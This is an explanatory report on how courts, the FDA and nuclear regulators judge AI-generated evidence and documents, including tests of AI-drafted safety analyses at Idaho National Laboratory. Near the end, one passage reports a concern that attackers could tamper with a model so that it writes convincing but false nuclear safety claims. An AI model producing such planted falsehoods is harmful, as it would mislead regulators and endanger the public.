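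There was also a dispute over borrowing Rule 702's wording. Testimony prepared for a January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit algorithms. The committee kept the wording because a separate standard would subject the same tool to different tests depending on whether an expert testified.

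LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that dozens of public comments called the first draft overbroad, premature or likely to cause too many side disputes. Jeannine Kenney, a lawyer who opposed it, also argued that it was unnecessary because no lawyer would ever offer machine-learning evidence without an expert, and because the authentication rules can already guarantee reliability. Her second claim is mistaken, because those rules require much weaker proof. If her first claim is true, the rule would be harmless but would rarely apply. The federal magistrate judges' association, whose members often rule on expert evidence, thought it wiser to wait and see what problems arise, since a rule written now could soon be out of date.

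### The trouble with defining AI

In May 2026 the committee chose to consult technical experts and practising lawyers before publishing the redraft. They met in Boston on October 15. Baker Botts reports that the panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software.

The redraft's definition covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this includes a thermostat, which decides when to turn on the heating. The definition less clearly includes a program that calculates a car's speed from its skid marks, because an estimate of something that has already happened may not be a prediction. It is equally unclear whether the definition includes an AirTag that reports its location, so the new rule might not apply to *Gafford*.

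The thermostat would cause no trouble in practice, because the redraft keeps the first draft's other condition, that the output would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. That condition matters more than the definition of AI. If a police officer types the length of some skid marks into a program and reads out a speed, the jury needs to know whether the program is reliable, whether or not anyone would call it AI. Defining AI limits the rule and reassures people who worry that it would cover emails, but it may also create a new gap by leaving out conventional software that gives expert conclusions.

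Dropping the definition would still leave some hard cases, since judges would have to decide which outputs resemble expert testimony. Copying a phone is clearly different from analysing its contents, but many tools do both. Roth expected courts to agree, after a transition period, on which technologies they can accept without proof. Shapiro thought judicial notice was too subjective for that.

### Where the proposal stands

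On November 3, Overley (2026) reported in Law360 that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the effort to write evidence rules for AI. The reasons included the burden on litigators, the difficulty of defining AI, and the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology.

The slow rulemaking process is a difficulty for both sides. In May the committee calculated that even a rule published for comment that summer could not take effect before December 2028. The redraft would need another round of public comment, so if it were published in the summer of 2027, it could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the wait may reveal whether the problem is big enough to need a rule, but that will happen only if someone looks for cases in which no lawyer objected. If the committee waits for a clear example before it begins,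 federal courts will probably be without the rule for at least two years after the example appears.

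## How the US drug regulator judges AI results in an application

In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, published a draft procedure for judging AI results, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers AI models whose results a company uses to show that a drug or biological product, such as a vaccine, is safe, effective or well made. It defines AI in the same way as the redraft of Rule 707, the proposed federal rule on AI evidence.

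Nearly two years later, the FDA has neither finalised nor revised the draft. Its website still marks the draft "Not for implementation", and even a final version would only make recommendations. Under an executive order from September 2026, federal agencies, including the FDA, now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

Companies began submitting AI elements before there was a final version. The FDA's drug and biologics centres received one submission with AI elements in 2016 and had received more than 1,000 by June 2026, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*, a report from the drug industry's annual meeting. Most of the submissions concern cancer. In clinical trials, companies use AI to select patients, establish what the trial will measure and predict outcomes.

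The draft does not cover AI that companies use to discover drugs, which makes sense because a molecule proposed by AI still has to pass the ordinary tests. It also does not cover AI used only to save labour, such as drafting the application, provided this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

### Seven steps

The FDA wants to know whether there is enough evidence to trust a model's output in one context of use, meaning the specific role the output plays in answering a specific question. A model can be credible in one role and not in another. The draft sets out seven steps for the company:

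1. State the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that bears on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible, with more work for a riskier model.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any deviations from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

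Writing the plan first makes it harder for a company to try many cut-offs and report the best one, because the company has to explain any departure from the plan. The protection is stronger if the FDA has seen the plan before the test. The agency "strongly encourages" companies to discuss the plan early but does not require them to.

Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong answer would be, taking into account how likely that harm is. The company rates the two separately, and model risk rises with either. Decision consequence does not depend on how the company uses the model, because sending the wrong patient home is equally dangerous whether a model or a doctor decides.

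The FDA took these ideas from engineering. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much to trust a computer model of a medical device. For example, an engineer might use a model to calculate how much a heart valve's frame bends with each heartbeat. If laboratory tests also measure the bending, the calculation has little influence on the decision and needs less checking than if it were the only evidence.

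V&V 40 was written for physics-based models, and the FDA borrowed from it only for the first three steps. The later steps had to differ because a model that learned from patient records has no equations like those for bending metal, which hold, within known limits, even for frames that nobody has tested. The model's credibility depends on how closely the people in its data resemble the people it will assess, so much of the fourth step is about data.

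### One model for patients and one for vials

The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. Drug B is an injection that comes in multidose vials, and its manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level in images of every vial.

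| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants are at low risk and do not need monitoring in hospital? | Do the vials meet the specifications for fill volume? |
| Model's role | Predicts the risk of the reaction from baseline characteristics and laboratory values | Looks for wrong volumes in images of the vials |
| Other evidence | None | The manufacturer measures the volume in a sample from each batch |
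| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High, because the reaction could happen where the participant can't get proper treatment | High, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The sample of vials is the only reason Drug B's model gets the lower rating, and how much protection the sample provides depends on how many vials a fault affects. Suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials from each batch. If a faulty pump underfills a fifth of the batch, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one bad vial. If an occasional fault underfills 2% of the batch, the chance is only 33%, and the AI is the only check on nearly all the vials.

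The medium rating is still reasonable if the manufacturer previously relied on the sample alone, because an AI that missed a bad vial would leave patients no worse off than before. It would be less reasonable if the manufacturer used the AI to justify measuring fewer vials.

### How much proof each model needs

The FDA's examples stop at the third step, so the draft does not describe the tests that either company would have to run. It gives general rules instead. For some low-risk models, the agency may ask for minimal information. For high-risk models, it may ask for everything on its list and more, and the performance criteria should be stricter. The draft does not say what a medium rating requires, and it sets no pass mark for any level. The full list covers:

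- the model's inputs, outputs and design, and why the company chose that approach
- the data used to build the model, including who or what labelled them and whether they represent the patients or the manufacturing process
- the training method, including any model that the company started from and did not train itself
- tests on separate data, with confidence intervals for every performance figure

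Separate data could come from a different clinical trial for Drug A, or from different batches for Drug B. If a person works with the model, the company should test the person and the model together, as the experiments on doctors did.

Every earlier participant stayed in hospital, so Drug A's company knows who had the reaction, including people the model would have sent home. This is a big advantage over bail researchers, who lack comparable information about jailed defendants.

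Even so, proving that the model is safe takes many participants. Suppose that 5% have the reaction, and that the model has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Out of 1,000 participants, it would send 670 home, and 5 of those, or one in 134, would have the reaction there. The company could truthfully say that more than 99% of its low-risk ratings were right, but that figure is less useful because it would be 95% even if people were sent home at random. With so few reactions, the true reaction rate among people sent home could be as high as 1.7%.

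Many trials are much smaller. If the company tested the model on 100 participants and none of the 67 it sent home had a reaction, the true reaction rate among people it sends home could still be more than 4%, which is hardly better than the rate without a model. Hussein Ezzeldin, an FDA policy adviser, told the industry meeting that AI models are good at finding patterns but "not good at finding rare events", which is what Drug A's model would have to do.

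### When a model falls short

A judge who finds software unreliable for a case usually has to exclude its output. The FDA has more choices, because it can ask a company to give the model a smaller role. If either the company or the agency decides that the evidence does not match the risk, the draft lists five possible outcomes. For Drug A, they might look like this:

| Outcome in the draft | What Drug A's company might do |
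|---|---|
| Add other evidence, so that the model has less influence | Send participants home only if a blood test some hours after the dose is also normal |
| Test more rigorously or add development data | Include records from more trials |
| Add controls that reduce the risk | Have participants stay near the hospital with a monitor |
| Change the modelling approach | Replace a complex model with a simple rule based on a few laboratory values |
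| Reject or revise the context of use | Keep everyone in hospital, or use the model only to decide whom nurses check most often |

Adding evidence is probably the most tempting choice because it lowers the rating without improving the model. It works only if the new evidence can contradict the model. A blood test can do that, but a doctor's review doesn't if the doctor approves every low-risk rating.

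### Requests for worked examples

Drug companies' main complaint is that two short examples are not enough. Anindita Saha, an FDA official, said the agency had heard "loud and clear" that industry wants practical examples. Tala Fakhouri, who wrote AI policy at the FDA and left in the summer of 2025, agrees. She now works for Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug makers. She told Trang (2026), in *A former AI regulator, now in industry*, that the FDA had kept the guidance vague to be flexible, but companies were reading it as conservatively as possible because they feared inspections.

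Fakhouri's example is a large company that wanted to use the chatbot Claude to translate a program from one programming language to another. The FDA's guidance on validating software dates from 2002, and companies used to satisfy it with a screenshot of every click. She called doing the same for Claude "insane", since a chatbot may give a different answer each time. A better check for this task is to run the old and new programs on the same data and compare the results, and then it hardly matters how the new program was written.

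Fakhouri also blames the FDA. She said that inspectors do not always follow the agency's guidance, that some divisions are more cautious than others, and that the 2025 job cuts eliminated an office whose work included making sure staff knew about new guidance. Her employer advises companies on these matters, so it has an interest in clearer rules, but Saha's account of the comments supports her main point.

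The FDA's drug centre plans a guidance supplement on checking AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year.

### Principles shared with Europe

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, published ten *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*. They include a clear context of use, a risk-based approach, documented data and management of the model throughout its life. Most of this is already in the FDA's draft. The principles matter mainly because a company that wants to sell a drug in both the US and the EU can expect the two agencies to ask similar questions.

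Lawyers disagree about how binding the principles are. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) says they make traceable, suitable data a mandatory prerequisite, while Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) calls their adoption voluntary. Jones Day is right about the principles themselves, which FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* presents as something industry "can consider". But older rules on data in drug applications do bind companies. Crowell & Moring also points to ICH M15, an international guideline adopted two weeks after the principles. It covers AI among other models used in drug development and sets expectations for how companies verify and validate them.

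### No public test of the framework

No published drug application shows the FDA working through the seven steps. When someone at the industry meeting asked whether the agency would release information about its 1,000 submissions, Saha said that some of it was confidential and that the FDA was looking for the best way to share what it could.

The three examples offered by IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, show how little evidence there is of the way the regulator judges AI results. The first is a made-up manufacturing scenario, and the second is an analysis done after the fact. The third is the official qualification of AIM-NASH, a tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in drug trials. Qualification approves a tool for a stated use in drug development and is separate from the approval of any drug. The pathologist remains responsible for the final reading, which should reduce the model's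 influence.

### Who decides how risky a model is

The company proposes the risk rating, and a lower rating means less work. Influence is the easier of the two ratings to understate, because the company also decides what other evidence to list in the context of use. For example, a manufacturer could list a sampling test that would rarely catch the faults its AI misses. If the company consults the FDA early, a reviewer can object. But for some uses, such as monitoring side effects after a drug is on sale, companies generally keep the documents and provide them only on request, for example at an inspection.

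Fakhouri's account suggests that many companies currently test their models too much rather than too little. Fear of inspectors may therefore be a fairly good safeguard, but it will weaken if inspections become rarer. Publishing each model's rating and test results once a drug is approved would be a better safeguard, because outsiders could then compare how companies rated similar models.

Companies are also the first to judge whether the framework applies to them. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write its product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) reports that when investigators found gaps in how the company had validated its process, its representatives allegedly said they had not known of the requirements because the AI had not flagged them. These documents determined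 how the company made its drugs, although drafting them sounds like the kind of paperwork that the draft guidance leaves out.

### Models that change after approval

For most applications, the FDA assesses a fixed set of results that a model produced at one time. But a model that inspects vials stays in use for years after approval, and its performance can fall if the manufacturer changes the glass, the lighting or the camera. Some models also adjust themselves as new data arrive. The draft recommends that manufacturers monitor performance continuously, decide in advance what will trigger a new test and repeat parts of the credibility plan after a significant change. They should report changes that affect performance to the FDA. They can also agree with the FDA beforehand on changes they may make without asking.

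This arrangement depends on the manufacturer noticing the change. Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) points out that drug companies often use AI models from other firms. A supplier may update its model without knowing that a vial inspection system depends on it, so the manufacturer needs a contract that requires notice of updates or lets the manufacturer keep using the old version.

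Drug B's manufacturer can easily detect a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy by measuring 20 vials from each of 100 batches, which gives 2,000 comparisons between the AI's readings and the true volume. Drug A's company would learn of a decline only when more participants became dangerously ill at home.

The same difference matters for an idea the FDA's device centre raised in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the centre is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, with repeated benchmark tests and clinicians reviewing samples of the output. That could work well for products whose mistakes are easy to detect and correct, as with the vials. It would work poorly for a model like Drug A's, where the first sign of a mistake may be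 a death.

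## AI-drafted safety analyses for nuclear plants

Since 2025, US government laboratories and several companies have used language models to draft safety analyses for nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, now uses AI tools in its work too. A plant's owner could run it for forty years on a flawed safety analysis and never find out, because the accident that would expose the flaw is so unlikely. Drug A's maker, by contrast, will find out if its model sends the wrong people home, because some of them will fall ill.

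### The report and the people who answer for it

A safety analysis report describes a plant, how it could fail and why a failure would not expose people to dangerous radiation. It might, for example, state how fast the containment building leaks under pressure, then use that rate to calculate the dose to someone at the site fence after an accident. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The applicant must give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". British applicants write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the plant is acceptably safe for a stated use.

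Even when a company uses a chatbot to draft a US application, an officer of the company still signs it under oath or affirmation, and federal rules still require its contents to be complete and accurate in every material respect.

NRC staff then send written questions, audit the records behind the report and repeat some calculations with their own computer codes. The process is slow. The NRC spent over 250,000 staff hours on NuScale's small reactor and evaluated about two million pages, according to *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026), a plan for testing AI drafts at Idaho National Laboratory. NuScale's application took seven years and cost $500 million, according to *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a talk by an Argonne National Laboratory manager. An executive order now sets a limit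 of 18 months.

The Department of Energy (DOE) has a separate route for test reactors that it authorises itself. This route relies on a similar document, the documented safety analysis, which starts as a preliminary version. The first AI projects worked with these documents.

### Why a clean record proves so little

Suppose a reactor has a probability p of a serious accident in any year, and nobody has seen one in n years of operation. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below some value, n must be large enough that a reactor with that value would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

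(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

The NRC uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to a reactor's core. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below this would take 29,956 reactor-years without core damage. With a little over 400 power reactors in the world, that would take more than seventy years. A single core-damage accident would raise the number needed to about 47,000 reactor-years.

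The trials must also be independent. If one earthquake could damage six reactors on the same site, a year without an accident there counts as fewer than six separate trials. A new design starts with no reactor-years of operation.

Reviewers have to check an AI-drafted safety analysis because they cannot wait for an accident to reveal its errors. A report can contain thousands of statements, and wrong ones are common enough for reviewers to count.

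### What the Idaho team found

In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory, a DOE lab, announced a project with Microsoft to generate engineering and safety analysis reports. One of the lab's directors called it "a big deal for the nuclear licensing process" (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025). Microsoft's tool searches a project's engineering documents and passes the relevant extracts to a language model, which drafts each section to a template.

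Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, published the results of the first test that February. The tool drafted one chapter, a general description of the plant and its safety case, for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in an Idaho test building that can host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. The team and the laboratory's nuclear safety analysts found several kinds of error:

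- The draft gave the building's maximum leak rate as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, when the design document says 5,500.
- It gave a reactor power of 600 megawatts, thirty times what the building can host.
- It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which this reactor does not rely on.
- It contained leftover instructions, first-person remarks and parts of conversations between AI agents.

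Whether the draft's incorrect leak limit is dangerous depends on where an engineer uses it. A building that leaked 9,000 cubic centimetres per second would pass the draft's limit but fail the real one. In a dose calculation, the same mistake would be cautious because it would overstate the leak.

The team gave the same prompt for one section to two newer chatbots and scored all three drafts from 1 to 5.

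| | Microsoft tool with GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Both newer models got the leak rate right, but ChatGPT got full marks for correctness even though it left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The Microsoft tool was using a model almost two years old because the government's secure cloud had not approved anything newer than the GPT-4 series. Safety specialists had not written the prompts, and the tool's check for consistency between sections was not working. One section is too small a sample to estimate an error rate for any of the models.

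When the team then lowered the tool's threshold for how closely an extract had to match the request, the draft gained features such as a secondary control centre, which many nuclear plants have but which the project's documents did not clearly support. Another study by the Idaho National Laboratory (2026) found that the best models answered questions about plant documents with up to 100% accuracy, but gave wrong answers after slight changes to the prompt. Someone who reads only the finished report would not know how the prompt or the settings had shaped it.

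### Time saved, as announced and as measured

The safety analysts estimated that starting from the AI's chapter would take about half as long as writing one by hand, but nobody timed either method. The report's abstract says the tool "is expected to" halve the effort, while a later section calls the reduction "demonstrated".

The team had planned a better test, in which independent experts would compare the AI's text section by section with the DOE-approved analysis for the same building, and DOE staff would hold a mock review. But the team used a newer template, so it had no human-written chapter to compare with, and the February evaluation did not include a mock review.

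In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a second project, in which Everstar's tool Gordian had converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages equivalent to part of an NRC application. This took one day, while a team would typically need four to six weeks. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), an expert reviewer called the result "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. The tool still needed work on distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range.

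| Announced saving | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Half the drafting effort (Idaho) | Analysts' estimate after reading one chapter |
| Up to half the time for both drafting and NRC or DOE review (DOE) | A projection that appears, in almost the same words, in the Idaho team's plan |
| One day instead of four to six weeks (DOE) | The tool's running time, set against a typical team's time for the whole task |
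| 65% less time and up to 77% less labour in NRC reviews (Dave) | An analysis of past exchanges, without a trial on a live application |

The tool did produce 208 pages in a day, but that figure leaves out the time experts spent writing its instructions and checking its output. The DOE was still developing a way to grade Gordian's performance, so it had no error rate to publish. Both drafts described reactors that nobody has applied to build, so neither agency has had to accept or reject them.

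Dave's proposal goes further and would have AI agents handle routine exchanges between the NRC and applicants. An analysis of more than 1,200 documents found that 95% of these exchanges involved no issue that could block an application. That is a good argument for speeding them up, but the NRC may be able to identify the other 5% only by asking the questions. Agents would need to recognise serious problems at least as reliably as NRC staff do, and a trial could test this on past applications with known problems.

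The NRC has a tool called SimplifAI that retrieves and generates text for licensing and oversight work (NRC). The agency's slides also list reviews of licence renewals and power increases among the uses of generative AI (NRC). If applicants and reviewers use similar models, the reviewer's model may miss a hazard that the applicant's model left out.

### Language models and engineers' hazard lists

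The Idaho chapter was mostly description, but the harder part of a safety analysis is thinking of what could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, engineers go through a process part by part and ask what would happen if, for example, the flow were too high, too low or reversed. In another method, STPA, they look for commands that would be dangerous to give or omit in a particular situation.

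*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects the results of several experiments. In one, 64% of a language model's answers about hazards contained something useful. In another, only 19–37% of the HAZOP scenarios from four leading models were valid. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025), ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA and a second method unaided, and both models' work had weaknesses. Most of these models are old, and newer ones have probably improved.

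Most of these figures are counts of mistakes in what the models wrote. Missed hazards are harder to count because nobody has a complete list of hazards. Siddique points out that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) for the same system, and that people often discover new kinds of failure only through accidents. A study can measure how many of the hazards listed by engineers a model also finds, but the engineers' list has gaps too.

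Siddique's main concern is that engineers who read an AI-generated list of hazards first may find fewer of the hazards it misses. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and a model finds 50%, and the hazards that one misses are no harder for the other to find. If they work separately and combine their lists, they find 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%. If the engineer starts from the model's list and finds fewer than 40% of the hazards missing from it, the pair does worse than the engineer alone. Siddique suggests several reasons engineers might find fewer, including that checking a list takes up time they would otherwise spend looking for what is missing. The paper is theoretical, and its estimate that checking takes 60–70% of the effort is Siddique's own. But the remedy is easy, because engineers can write their own lists before opening the model's.

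Researchers have also tested models on assurance arguments, the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim of safety. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites a comparison that found models' arguments "relatively good" but not good enough to certify critical systems without people. Models also make mistakes as reviewers. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed the safety case for a drug infusion pump and reported that two claims with the same label lacked evidence, although one of them had it.

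### Checking a draft before anything goes wrong

The most direct check is to trace each statement to its source, as the Idaho reviewers did when they compared the leak rate with the design document. Suppose each of the 208 pages contained twenty checkable statements, or 4,160 in all. If a reviewer traced 300 at random and found no errors, up to about 1% of the statements, or about 40, could still be wrong at 95% confidence. It is worth tracing every number used in safety calculations.

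Tracing a draft's claims to their sources does not reveal omissions, such as the protection system that ChatGPT left out. It can also miss a number that appears in the source but is misinterpreted in the draft. If a draft presents the top of a pump's normal pressure range as its safety limit, the citation will still lead to the page where that number appears.

Recalculation can catch some mistakes in an AI-drafted safety analysis. A second team models the same accident with a different computer code, ideally one written by other people, and compares the results. This works only if the team takes its inputs from the original design documents. If both calculations use the same wrong leak rate, both will give a wrong dose and the comparison won't reveal the error.

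Independent reviewers can also help estimate how many errors remain. If one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 15, with 12 in common, the second has caught 60% of the first's errors. That suggests about 25 errors in total, of which the two have found 23. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same kind of error.

Planting errors in a draft tests how well reviewers find them. Suppose a company plants 20 errors and the reviewers find 16 of them, along with 12 real ones. If the real errors are equally easy to find, the draft had about 15, and about 3 remain. Real errors may well be harder to find, as the experiments on doctors suggested, so 3 is a minimum estimate. The Idaho team asked analysts to comment on the chapter but did not plant errors in it. The next test could easily do so, provided someone kept a list of the planted errors and removed them all afterwards.

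All of these checks need records of how the tool produced the draft. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI safety tool. The hazards it lists include unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed before errors are resolved.

### Whether writing the report is part of being safe

The AI Now Institute argues that the process of producing a safety analysis matters more than the document, because the process is meant to ensure that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. A convincing AI-generated draft with small errors could defeat that purpose, especially since automation bias makes people more likely to accept such errors. The institute wants the US government to ban generative AI in nuclear permitting (AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*).

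Some of the institute's evidence is weak. It contrasts the 95–99% reliability expected of nuclear systems with scores below 50% for GPT-4o and Claude. Those scores come from a 2024 test of short factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, whereas licensing tools look up the documents. The institute also predicts that careful review of AI drafts would take longer than writing without AI. The Idaho analysts expected the opposite, and nobody has timed the work.

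Its argument about understanding is harder to dismiss. The Idaho team saw it as an advantage that people who were not nuclear safety specialists had produced the draft. For a company's first reactor, that could mean nobody on the staff had worked through the analysis in detail. The DOE's answer is that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". That could be enough if the experts did the hazard analysis and the AI only wrote it up, but it is a weaker safeguard if the experts first saw the reasoning in the AI's draft.

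In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman looked for scientific evidence behind such uses. According to the AI Now Institute, they found no study of how automation affects the people who supervise it, and warned that this new role "might set the human up to fail". The Idaho evaluation does not fill that gap, because it did not measure how much its reviewers understood or what they missed.

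Security is another worry. The AI Now Institute fears that companies will hand sensitive reactor data to AI firms, and that attackers could tamper with a model so that it writes convincing but false safety claims. The Idaho team reasonably addressed the first concern by keeping its data in a government cloud, but that meant using an older model that made more mistakes.

### What the regulators ask for

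In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The principles sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how autonomously the AI acts, much as the FDA combines decision consequence with model influence.

| | AI informs people's decisions | AI acts with little or no human intervention |
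|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Developers may have more freedom | Operators must maintain the system so that it does not degrade |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | People can verify the output first, and need a robust way of doing so | People may not have time to verify the output, so the AI or a backup must work |

A tool that drafts a safety analysis seems to belong in the bottom left box, which includes systems that help to design safety equipment. The regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, and do not want safety to depend on any single element. But the principles are neither requirements nor guidance, and each country will make its own assessment. The principles also set no maximum error rate for drafts or their reviewers.

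Caroline Carusone, chief AI officer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said in September 2026 that AI must save staff time "without compromising the quality or independence of our regulatory decisions" (FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*). Another official said the commission's experts are "always validating" what the tools produce (FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*).

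Two changes will make errors in AI-drafted safety analyses harder to catch. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from Department of Energy (DOE) and military reactor projects. The commission says the rule does not allow it "to forego an independent review", but according to National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026), draft guidance would let staff adjust the depth of their review for features that the DOE has already examined. An error in an AI-drafted DOE analysis could then be carried into an application that AI has converted from DOE documents, and reach NRC staff who have been told that another agency has checked it.

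The commission is also losing experienced people. Bradley Crowell, one of its members, told Congress that those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks" (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. If applicants can produce 208 pages in a day, the remaining reviewers may have more to read, and the errors hardest to spot, such as a missing hazard, take the most experience to notice.
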